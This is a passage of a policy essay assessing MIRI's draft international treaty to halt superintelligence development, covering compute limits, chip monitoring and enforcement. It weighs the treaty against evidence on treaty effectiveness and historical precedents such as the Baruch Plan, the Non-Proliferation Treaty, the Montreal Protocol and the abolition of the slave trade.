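Something similar happened in 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb, asked colleagues to keep quiet about experiments suggesting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and Szilard and his colleagues then published too.

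Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. The scientists can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can consider what being the only one in favour would imply, since the others' reluctance is evidence against acting. A sensible bidder at an auction reasons the same way, knowing that the winner is often whoever overestimated the prize. The scientists can also defer to the group, for instance by following a majority vote even when they feel sure the majority is wrong. Deferring can be a mistake, though, because groups can be too timid and a lone dissenter is sometimes right.

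These remedies work best on people who want to do good and are willing to doubt themselves. An AI company also answers to investors and competes with rivals, and its leaders may have joined because they were unusually optimistic. They probably have to be required to defer to the group.

### How the MIRI draft works

Scher and colleagues write that "for a halt to be effective, it must extend to all countries", but their plan needs only a few governments to consent, as long as the rest comply. The United States and China would form an Executive Council and lead a coalition, which would recruit other states and restrain any that stayed out. In November 2025, answering objections about non-members, MIRI added Taiwan and the Netherlands as necessary partners because of their place in the chip supply chain.

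MIRI's team first planned something closer to a world institution. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has all members meet in a conference and a fifteen-seat council take most decisions by majority vote. The later design has two council members, the United States and China, each with a veto. This makes the agreement much easier to start and adjust, but it has a serious weakness: surprise inspections need unanimous council approval, so either country could block inspections of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which the agreement encourages.

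The main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Members would have to report any training run above 10²² operations, with its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve it in writing. Members could not exceed 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

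To stop people from training in secret, the coalition would monitor every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a hobbyist could not easily break the rules by accident. Owners could keep their chips and still run existing models. Large data centres could stay where they are, while smaller clusters might have to move into a monitored building.

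The timetable for finding those clusters looks optimistic. Members would have 120 days to locate and register all of them, yet an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Large clusters are much easier to find, because a site with more than 10,000 chips is big, gives off heat and needs a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues want monitors at those sites on the first day.

The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, training spread across many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, place auditors inside some organisations and check that larger training runs used only techniques on an approved list. Whistleblowers could claim asylum.

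Under MIRI's draft, coalition members would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the coalition. They would also ban imports of AI services from those countries, so that careless companies could not undercut careful ones, and offer supervised computing power to countries that joined. If sanctions failed to stop a dangerous project, members could sabotage or attack it. This is far from universal consent. Middle powers might also prefer not to leave the matter to the superpowers. Eva B, writing on the forum LessWrong, argues that a middle power that sides with a superpower has little or no control over whether its ally averts the danger. The post proposes that middle powers agree to form their own coalition and try to deter everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. This agreement is meant to complement inspection rules like those in MIRI's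 draft. But the United States and China could put heavy pressure on the coalition's members one at a time.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also favours new arrangements over traditional arms control. Its contributors suggest an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Such a cartel could let civilian development continue, but MIRI's draft has to stop dangerous development by anyone.

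### Allies against a common danger

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares rivals running such a coalition together to defensive alliances between former enemies. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia. Britain and the United States joined with the Soviet Union against Hitler, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. On this view, if leaders came to see superintelligence as at least as dangerous as the Nazis, they would put their rivalry aside and accept enormous costs. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual GDP.

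The comparison fits better than the usual one with nuclear non-proliferation, because the nuclear powers kept their own bombs, while MIRI wants nobody to have a superintelligence. MIRI concedes that people may doubt whether the AI threat is clear, external or possible to defeat, and expects the threat to become clearer with time.

Timing is the bigger problem. Stalin joined Britain only after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union. Two years earlier, when an alliance might have prevented the war, he had signed a pact with Hitler. A coalition against superintelligence has to form before the attack, because afterwards may be too late. The seven alliances on MIRI's list were also short, lasting between two and ten years, and the Chinese parties were fighting each other again well before Japan surrendered. Alliances may be a good guide to how a halt could begin, but Scher and colleagues say a halt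 might have to last for decades.

### Cheaper training and models already released

A fixed limit on computing power gets weaker as training gets more efficient. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, an ability that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²², the level at which monitoring starts.

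A month after publishing the draft, the same team found evidence of a much faster fall. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall from models released between 2023 and 2025. It predicted a fall of about twentyfold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. At twentyfold, the four years would shrink to about eighteen months.

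These estimates are uncertain. One commenter on the post found a 16- to 26-fold fall in the cost of reaching a given test score reasonable, but thought it overstated real algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the cost falls severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates almost tenfold. Much of the gain may come from better training data, which a ban on new algorithms alone would not cover. The estimates also come from a period when followers could learn from steadily improving leading models, and a halt would remove that advantage.

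In response, MIRI would restrict the research itself and let the coalition's technical director lower the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days without the council's approval. This is the weakest part of the draft. Replying to fears of covert projects in November 2025, MIRI cited early evidence that researchers had developed about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s. Chip controls would not catch that work. MIRI also admitted in the reply that it had no precise definition of restricted research and hadn't settled how to verify the ban.

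The main hope is that few people can do this research. The top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and the author guesses that removing the best 500 researchers would slow algorithmic progress to about a third of its present speed. But this assumes humans do the research. The author warned that verification would become harder once AI could do it, and by November 2026 METR had found AI speeding up work inside Anthropic. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but that was a year ago.

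Openly released models are a related difficulty because anyone can copy their published weights. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and many of them were openly released. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall those models and try only to prevent large improvements to them, by banning further training beyond 10²³ operations. But by their own figures, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks, so the ban depends more on the law and on informers than on chip controls. Limits on training also come too late if somebody releases a model that is already dangerous to run, which is Scher and colleagues' main reason for wanting to stop early.

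### Secret projects

The covert-projects reply includes a rough guess that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring. By Scher and colleagues' figures, even 10,000 H100s working together could perform 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day. Smugglers may already have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

However, scattered hidden chips are much less dangerous than a hidden data centre. Gathering 10,000 of them in one place would create a site that satellites and electricity records can reveal. Chips also wear out, and the coalition would watch the few factories able to replace them. A reader asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying chips and hiring researchers. MIRI replied that governments would crack down on smuggling, and that few people have the necessary skills and most of them would face strong social pressure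 to refuse. That answer seems fair for cartels, but less so for a major government with its own chip industry and secret military sites.

Outside work on inspection partly supports MIRI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would combine special hardware in each data centre with a jointly trusted facility that checks the results without exposing private data. The report offers less hope of verifying AI in mobile devices such as weapons. MIRI would start with inspectors on site and shut down any chips they could not check.

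All this relies on what MIRI calls "verification at gunpoint". Leaders who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would demand whatever proof they needed, and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused. So the inspections depend on a shared belief about the danger, and MIRI accepts that governments do not hold that belief yet.

### The missing exit

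There is no agreement on when the halt should end. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions, including an alignment research field with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to build the first one. They leave the details open, partly because later leaders will know more. They also think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but still not be enough.

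This vagueness may make a government hesitate to give up a technology for an unknown period. The two vetoes make the problem worse, because the council can change the agreement only if both members consent. The more cautious member could therefore prolong the halt indefinitely. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since the more pessimistic member decides. The impatient member's only remaining option would be to leave.

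The draft makes leaving hard on paper by requiring a departing state to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that they found no real precedent for such terms. A small country might have to obey them, but it is hard to imagine anyone forcing them on the United States or China. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures that negotiators could add, such as switches that let each superpower permanently disable the other's chips, or hardware locks that need regular approval from several countries, but these would have to be in place before a dispute began.

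## How often treaties have worked

Some of the terms in MIRI's draft have no precedent, but governments have made many treaties on other subjects, and that experience is the best guide to what they will accept and comply with. When people ask whether treaties work, they often treat four separate events as one: governments conclude a treaty, the states that matter join it, those states comply, and the problem shrinks. The first three can easily happen without the fourth.

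### Signing, joining, complying and solving

Nobody has a good base rate for how often treaty negotiations succeed, because treaty databases leave out the talks that collapsed. For instance, *How environmental treaties contribute to global health governance* draws on a collection of 2,280 environmental treaties concluded by 2017. The collection shows that governments often reach agreements, but it doesn't include their failed attempts.

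Treaties can attract nearly every country. All members of the United Nations except the United States have joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child. But the few countries that stay out can be the ones whose membership matters most. About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built nuclear weapons. Most treaties also let members withdraw, as *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) notes, and this may attract governments that would refuse a permanent commitment.

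Governments also mostly keep the treaties they join. In the early 1990s a group of political scientists and lawyers found that compliance was generally good even where nobody threatened penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but doubted that it was good news about cooperation.

Even a treaty that many governments join and keep may not solve the problem it addresses. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention had 181 members by 2019. That year, *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) tested its effect with figures from 71 countries, where people smoke more than 95 percent of the world's cigarettes. Consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, and it did not fall significantly faster after governments adopted the convention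 in 2003. Compared with a forecast from earlier trends, adults in rich and European countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year, while adults in poorer and Asian countries smoked over 500 more. The policies that the convention recommends, such as higher taxes and advertising bans, do reduce smoking where governments fully carry them out, but joining the convention did not ensure that governments would do so.

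### A review of 224 studies

Steven Hoffman also led the broadest attempt to find out whether treaties achieve their aims, which he describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Over ten years, his team reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effect in numbers. Only about 82 gave enough detail to be combined statistically, his colleague Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in August 2022.

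Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments intended. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman add in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, had some of the best social results. It was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries.

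The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of all. Studies linked it to worse human rights practices, more child labour and no improvement in health. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. This could explain why joining does no good, but it doesn't explain harm as easily. Perhaps governments needed the credit more where conditions were already getting worse. The finding also depends on the method. When researchers compared each member with a weighted blend of similar countries, they found that the convention improved children's health in less developed countries. The same researchers found no consistent effect with the methods that most such studies use.

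The team also compared four treaty features: rules on sharing information, oversight by monitors, complaints procedures, and enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Trade treaties worked with or without it. If this holds for AI, a treaty that relied on reporting and inspection alone would probably achieve little.

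But the finding on enforcement rests on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement provisions, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the finding therefore compares two treaties that had enforcement provisions with 31 that did not. This fits the theory that penalties matter, but it is too little evidence to persuade someone who doubts it.

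Treaties negotiated in smaller forums, which Poirier puts at fewer than about five countries, also seemed to do better. He and Hoffman call this pattern only suggestive. They attribute it to the need for consensus, since negotiators weaken the text each time another country has to accept it. Small groups may also be more like-minded from the start, in which case the results credited to their treaties came from agreement that already existed. Still, the pattern favours MIRI's later design, with two governments in charge, over its earlier one with a conference of all members.

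Studies that looked for changes soon after governments signed a treaty found the largest effects, studies of ratification found much smaller ones, and studies of the treaty's coming into force found none. Hoffman infers that treaties work mainly by changing norms and expectations, and less through their legal force. Poirier told Nautilus that the negotiations themselves might matter more than later enforcement, because officials meet, campaigners get involved and newspapers pay attention. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they are already changing course, so the treaty doesn't cause the change.

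Selection bias affects nearly all research on treaties. Countries do not join treaties at random, as Good Authority, a political science site, points out in an article on a child-labour convention. Members may have differed from non-members before they joined, and a simple comparison would attribute that difference to the treaty. This bias can make treaties look more or less effective than they are. Governments may join treaties they would have obeyed anyway, but they also negotiate treaties about problems that are getting worse, which can make a useful treaty look like a failure.

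The comparison between fields has another weakness. The review put all the results on one scale by converting each to a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by a measure of its uncertainty. This shows how clearly an effect differs from zero, but little about how large it is. Some of trade's lead may also come from better data, because customs officers have recorded trade in detail for decades, whereas nobody can count the wars that a security treaty prevented. In addition, the 53 treaties are a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of the more than 250,000 in existence. The review is good evidence that signing a treaty guarantees very little, but much weaker evidence that security treaties have no effect.

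### Easy music

Downs and colleagues use a story to explain why they doubt that good compliance shows treaties work. A school-board member who wants to cut music budgets attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse less, and fifteen in a district that hasn't cut rehearsals. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments can likewise choose treaties that are easy to keep.

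A treaty is deep, in their terms, if it makes states depart a long way from what they would have done without it. Cheating on a deep treaty is usually more tempting, so deterring it takes heavier punishment. Suppose a cheat gains *G* at once, then loses *L* in each of the next *T* periods while the others retaliate, and values each period only δ times as much as the one before. Cheating does not pay as long as

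*G* ≤ *L*(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

If δ is 0.95, two periods of punishment deter cheating for any gain up to about 1.85 times *L*, and permanent punishment deters it for any gain up to 19 times *L*. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. Two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

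The formula assumes that the others can punish the cheat afterwards. If a secret superintelligence put its owner beyond punishment, the right-hand side would fall to zero. Penalties for breaking an AI ban therefore have to take effect before a project succeeds.

Cold War arms control fits the argument well. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at about their existing number and let both sides add submarine missiles. SALT II, in 1979, would have let the two arsenals grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what each side had already planned. The START treaty of 1991 cut warheads by about 40 percent, but by then the Soviet system was collapsing, so it is hard to know how many weapons its successors would have kept without the treaty.

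Several governments cheated on the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set demanding limits on the size of warships. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. American officials missed most of Japan's violations and did little about the ones they noticed.

In trade, by contrast, governments strengthened the penalties as they deepened the commitments. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When they founded the World Trade Organization in 1995, they agreed that rulings would take effect unless every member rejected them. The United States has since crippled the appeals stage by blocking the appointment of judges, so strong penalties can weaken too. Deeper environmental treaties also tend to have stronger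 enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74 in one set. This suggests that a deep agreement without penalties is unlikely to work, though it does not prove that penalties make deep agreements possible, since governments that badly want a result may agree to both.

### The Baruch Plan

The nearest precedent for a halt to superintelligence is the United States' offer in June 1946 to give up the atomic bomb, which no other country yet had. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and inspect the rest. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect them.

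The order of steps in the Baruch Plan favoured the Americans. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the Soviet Union would first have to let outsiders survey its resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The United States could therefore learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process. *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, a recent LessWrong post, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise". The Soviet counter-proposal was just as lopsided. It required every country to destroy its atomic bombs within three months, when only the United States had any, and left each government to punish its own violators.

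On 30 December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the main principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported from the session that the text included Baruch's demand for no veto over punishment. Despite the vote, the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. Historians at the US Department of Energy consider the plan to have been a dead letter by early 1947.

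Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes the Soviet negotiator, Andrei Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. American support for the plan was also shallow. Many officials wanted the bomb to defend Europe cheaply and thought the Soviet Union would need many years to catch up, but it tested its first bomb in August 1949.

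Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. One of these causes would recur with AI. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed secrets that Stalin thought vital to Soviet security. There was no obvious compromise, and a government that fears attack has good reason to refuse such inspections even if it intends to comply with the treaty.

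Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways in which AI is a harder case. Private companies build it, it already has great economic value, and its dangers are harder to picture than a ruined city. But the great powers know far more about each other than they did in 1946. One failed negotiation is not enough to estimate a base rate, and a chance event, such as Stalin dying earlier, might have changed the result. Still, it is discouraging that the proposal failed when the horror of Hiroshima was recent and only one country had atomic bombs to dismantle.

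### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments later settled for a narrower aim. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The other members promised not to acquire any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. Many members never wanted a bomb or could not have built one. West Germany and Japan could rely on American nuclear protection instead. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret work in the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, as the Cold War and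 apartheid were ending.

The treaty's inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on the nuclear material that members declared. Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and inspectors uncovered the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then sought wider powers, but it has them only in countries that accept them.

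Punishing violators is harder still. The ordinary legal remedy for a serious breach is to suspend or end the treaty, but *Strong States' Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest* describes this as very unlikely for agreements of this kind, and it would also free the violator to build bombs. The Security Council can impose sanctions if no permanent member vetoes them. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its arsenal despite years of sanctions. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites without the Council's approval, so some enforcement comes from outside the treaty.

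This is an encouraging precedent for one part of the task with AI. Leading powers that control scarce materials and can offer protection have kept most latecomers from building a dangerous technology, and they did not have to give up their own.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required its members to give up a whole class of weapons, whether or not they already had them. This changed little for the United States. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers saw limited military use for them, and the country had a large nuclear arsenal to rely on instead.

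The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of its work took place inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people who lived or worked downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it until a Soviet scientist defected in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violations in 1992.

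The convention had no inspectors. Its members could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The members spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would endanger military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. The same trade-off between openness and security had obstructed the Baruch Plan more than fifty years earlier.

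Supporters of an AI ban often hope that a large secret project would soon leak. The Soviet programme lasted about fifteen years before an insider revealed its scale to the West. An AI project that needs a large data centre would be easier to find, but as training gets more efficient, a secret project becomes more like a laboratory than a missile base, and so harder to detect.

Most members seem to have obeyed the Biological Weapons Convention, and no government openly defends having biological weapons. It is hard to tell whether members obeyed because they had promised to, found the weapons repellent, or had better weapons.

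### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. These chemicals damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The first version would have halved the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and members later agreed to phase them out almost completely. Every UN member has joined. Production of the chemicals the treaty controls has fallen by about 99 percent, and a UN-backed scientific panel expects the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

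In 1996, Downs and colleagues questioned how much the Montreal Protocol had achieved. They pointed out that most of the early cuts in CFCs came before ratification, and quoted economists who thought the treaty merely recorded reductions that countries were willing to make anyway. This is plausible for the first round of cuts in rich countries. American officials had calculated that reducing CFCs would be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did it, and the chemical company DuPont was working on substitutes.

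Their objection is much weaker for the treaty's later years. Poorer countries used few CFCs in the 1980s, but were likely to use far more as their people bought refrigerators. Rich members set up a fund to pay for the switch to substitutes. The treaty also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. Scott Barrett, one of the economists whose doubts Downs and colleagues quoted, later credited the trade restrictions with much of the treaty's success, because they made joining more attractive as more countries joined.

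Violations of the Montreal Protocol were unusually easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. Air samples pointed to eastern China, the government cracked down, and emissions fell. Scientists could discover the problem without anyone inspecting a military site, but training an AI system leaves no similar trace in the air.

### The Pandemic Agreement

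The WHO Pandemic Agreement is a recent attempt at near-universal agreement. Conditions looked favourable, since no government wants a pandemic and COVID-19 had killed millions of people by the time countries decided to negotiate in December 2021. The World Health Assembly adopted the main text on 20 May 2025, but the United States had announced in January that it was leaving the WHO and took no part in the last rounds of negotiation.

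Countries still cannot sign the agreement because negotiators left the hardest part to an annex that is not finished. The annex would set out how countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and who gets the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Poorer countries want guaranteed supplies in return for their samples, while countries with large drug industries are wary of binding their companies.

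Talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex in September 2026 ended without consensus on basic points such as the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026) reports that positions were converging and that several delegations saw no reason to rush. That same month, one of the agreement's architects warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes described considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments now hope to finish the annex in time for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*,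 2026).

If they meet that date, they will have taken about five and a half years to finish the text, and 60 countries must then ratify it before it takes effect. AI talks that began now and moved at that speed would end in mid-2032. Governments can be much quicker, as when they negotiated the Montreal Protocol in about nine months of formal talks, but in that case a few producers mattered most and the first cuts were modest.

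### What governments have been willing to give up

The four older cases differ most in what governments had to sacrifice and what they could use instead.

| | Baruch Plan | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to join | The United States and the Soviet Union | Countries that could build a bomb but had not | Every country with a serious programme | Large producers, then fast-growing users |
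| What they gave up | The bomb and control of dangerous nuclear work | The option of building a bomb | A whole class of weapon | A useful family of chemicals |
| Substitutes | Conventional forces | Allies' protection | Nuclear and conventional weapons | New chemicals and processes |
| Inspection | Intrusive, by an international authority | Mainly of declared material at first, wider later | None | National reports and air samples |
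| Penalties | Swift punishment without a veto | Sanctions, sometimes force | Complaint to the Security Council | Trade restrictions |
| Result | No agreement | Far fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared | Wide membership and a vast Soviet violation | Production down about 99 percent |

In these cases, no great power gave up by treaty a technology that it considered decisive and could not replace. The Baruch Plan, which would have required that, failed. Smaller countries have sometimes given up a great deal. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, although Moscow kept control over their use. Ukraine sent them to Russia in return for money, fuel and assurances that the great powers would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, which will probably make other governments less willing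 to accept such assurances.

A government that expects a superintelligence to obey it would probably see the technology as decisive, and the historical record suggests that a ban would then be unlikely to work. But the comparison with the American bomb depends on that expectation, because the bomb was dangerous mainly to other countries and could not take over the government that built it. Leaders who doubted that they could control a superintelligence would be in a position closer to that of the United States over CFCs. They would also have substitutes, since MIRI's draft would still allow narrower AI systems. Supporters of a ban may therefore help most by establishing whether a superintelligence can be controlled, including with evidence that would convince generals.

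Shared values explain little of the success in these cases. Governments protected the ozone layer because ultraviolet light harms their own people. They lowered tariffs because each wanted access to the others' markets. The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined promises of technology with alliances and threats, and its members disagreed sharply about whether it was fair for five countries to keep nuclear weapons.

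The Biological Weapons Convention is the best candidate for an exception, because revulsion at using disease as a weapon is old and widespread. The Soviet government hid its programme instead of defending it, which suggests the moral rule had some force. But secrecy also protected the programme from any response, and the rule did not stop tens of thousands of people from working on it. Hoffman's review found that treaties had the worst results in human rights, where they appeal to values most directly. But its measures could easily miss slow changes in what people think is acceptable, and such changes have sometimes ended practices that no treaty could.

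## How moral values have changed across the world

Slavery is the clearest example of moral views changing almost everywhere. It was legal in most of the world in 1750, but today no country's law allows one person to own another. A few other changes have spread nearly as far. Almost every country that holds elections lets women vote in them, and hardly any government still claims a right to rule colonies. Even a generous list of such changes would be short, though, and it would leave out the campaigns that failed, such as the long international movement against alcohol.

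Law, professed belief and conduct often change at different times. According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), most Britons thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but no sizeable group was trying to end it before the early 1780s. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown discusses people who learned about the slave trade, were horrified, and did nothing. He thinks holding a principle without feeling compelled to act on it is part of ordinary moral life.

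In Brazil, the law changed before people's conduct did. The government banned slave imports in 1831 under British pressure, but traders landed more than half a million Africans before anyone seriously enforced the ban. A plan to halt AI development mainly needs people to act differently, so neither a sincere belief nor a signed law would be enough.

### How the slave trade ended

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, when British ships were carrying about half of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar. In 1833, it voted to free the slaves in most British colonies. France abolished slavery in 1794, after a slave revolt in what is now Haiti, but Napoleon restored it in 1802 and France did not abolish it again until 1848. The United States ended slavery in 1865, after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.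 Spain ended it in Cuba in 1886, and Brazil abolished it in 1888. Saudi Arabia abolished it in 1962, Oman in 1970 and Mauritania in 1981, though Mauritania did not make owning slaves a crime until 2007.

British abolitionists expected other countries to follow their example quickly. France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil agreed in principle to end the slave trade, but they resisted the terms that would have made their promises enforceable. Britain wanted its warships to have the right to search suspected slavers under any flag, and mixed courts of British and foreign officials to try the crews. As long as one country refused, slavers could fly its flag. Traders shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850.

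Britain gradually turned to force to end the slave trade. It kept fewer than ten ships off West Africa before 1835 and about thirty from 1844. Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without permission in 1839, and Brazilian ships in 1845. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, after which Brazil began to enforce its ban on importing slaves. In 1862, during its civil war, the United States agreed that it and Britain could search each other's ships, and Cuba banned further slave imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the trade.

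They estimate that this cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income each year for sixty years, and that some 5,000 people died, most of them from disease. By comparison, rich countries spent an average of 0.23 percent of national income on untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. The navy, courts and diplomats account for only 0.05 percentage points of the 1.8 percent. The largest items are the business that British slave traders and their suppliers gave up (0.55 points) and lost exports to the West Indies (0.54 points).

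The estimate therefore depends on how well those trades would have done if Britain had carried on, which nobody can observe. The separate items add up to 1.95 percent, more than the stated total, apparently because the total omits lost exports to West Africa. Still, even half of that would be a remarkable amount to spend on a policy that mainly helped foreigners.

Abolition remains incomplete. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. Few of them were slaves in the old legal sense, so this figure isn't comparable with nineteenth-century counts. But in 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State enslaved thousands of Yazidi women and girls in Iraq and published religious arguments for doing so. Abolition was still a great success because each person freed was a gain, whatever happened elsewhere, but it would have failed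 if a single slaveholder could have restored slavery everywhere.

### Conscience, profit and force

In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery because its sugar colonies were already in decline. Kaufmann and Pape regard this explanation as discredited. World sugar production reached a record in 1805, and Britain's share was rising. In the 35 years after Britain left the slave trade, sugar production in its West Indian colonies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

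Votes in Parliament also suggest that conviction mattered. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan on attempts to end the expensive naval patrols against the slave trade. They found that politicians voted to keep the patrols mainly because they opposed the trade on principle.

Self-interest explains more of Denmark's decision to ban its slave trade from 1803. The finance minister behind the decision owned many slaves. The trade mattered little to the Danish economy, and the African forts were costly to maintain. Danish officials also expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then pressure smaller countries.

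In Britain, the abolitionists' core supporters were Protestants outside the Church of England, known as Dissenters. They saw slavery as part of a wider corruption that included the aristocracy and the established church, and many feared that God would punish the whole nation for it. The three largest Dissenting churches included only about 3.5 percent of adults in 1807. But after Parliament widened the vote in 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate, and the two main parties were often so evenly matched that both needed their votes. In 1833 abolitionists delivered 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures.

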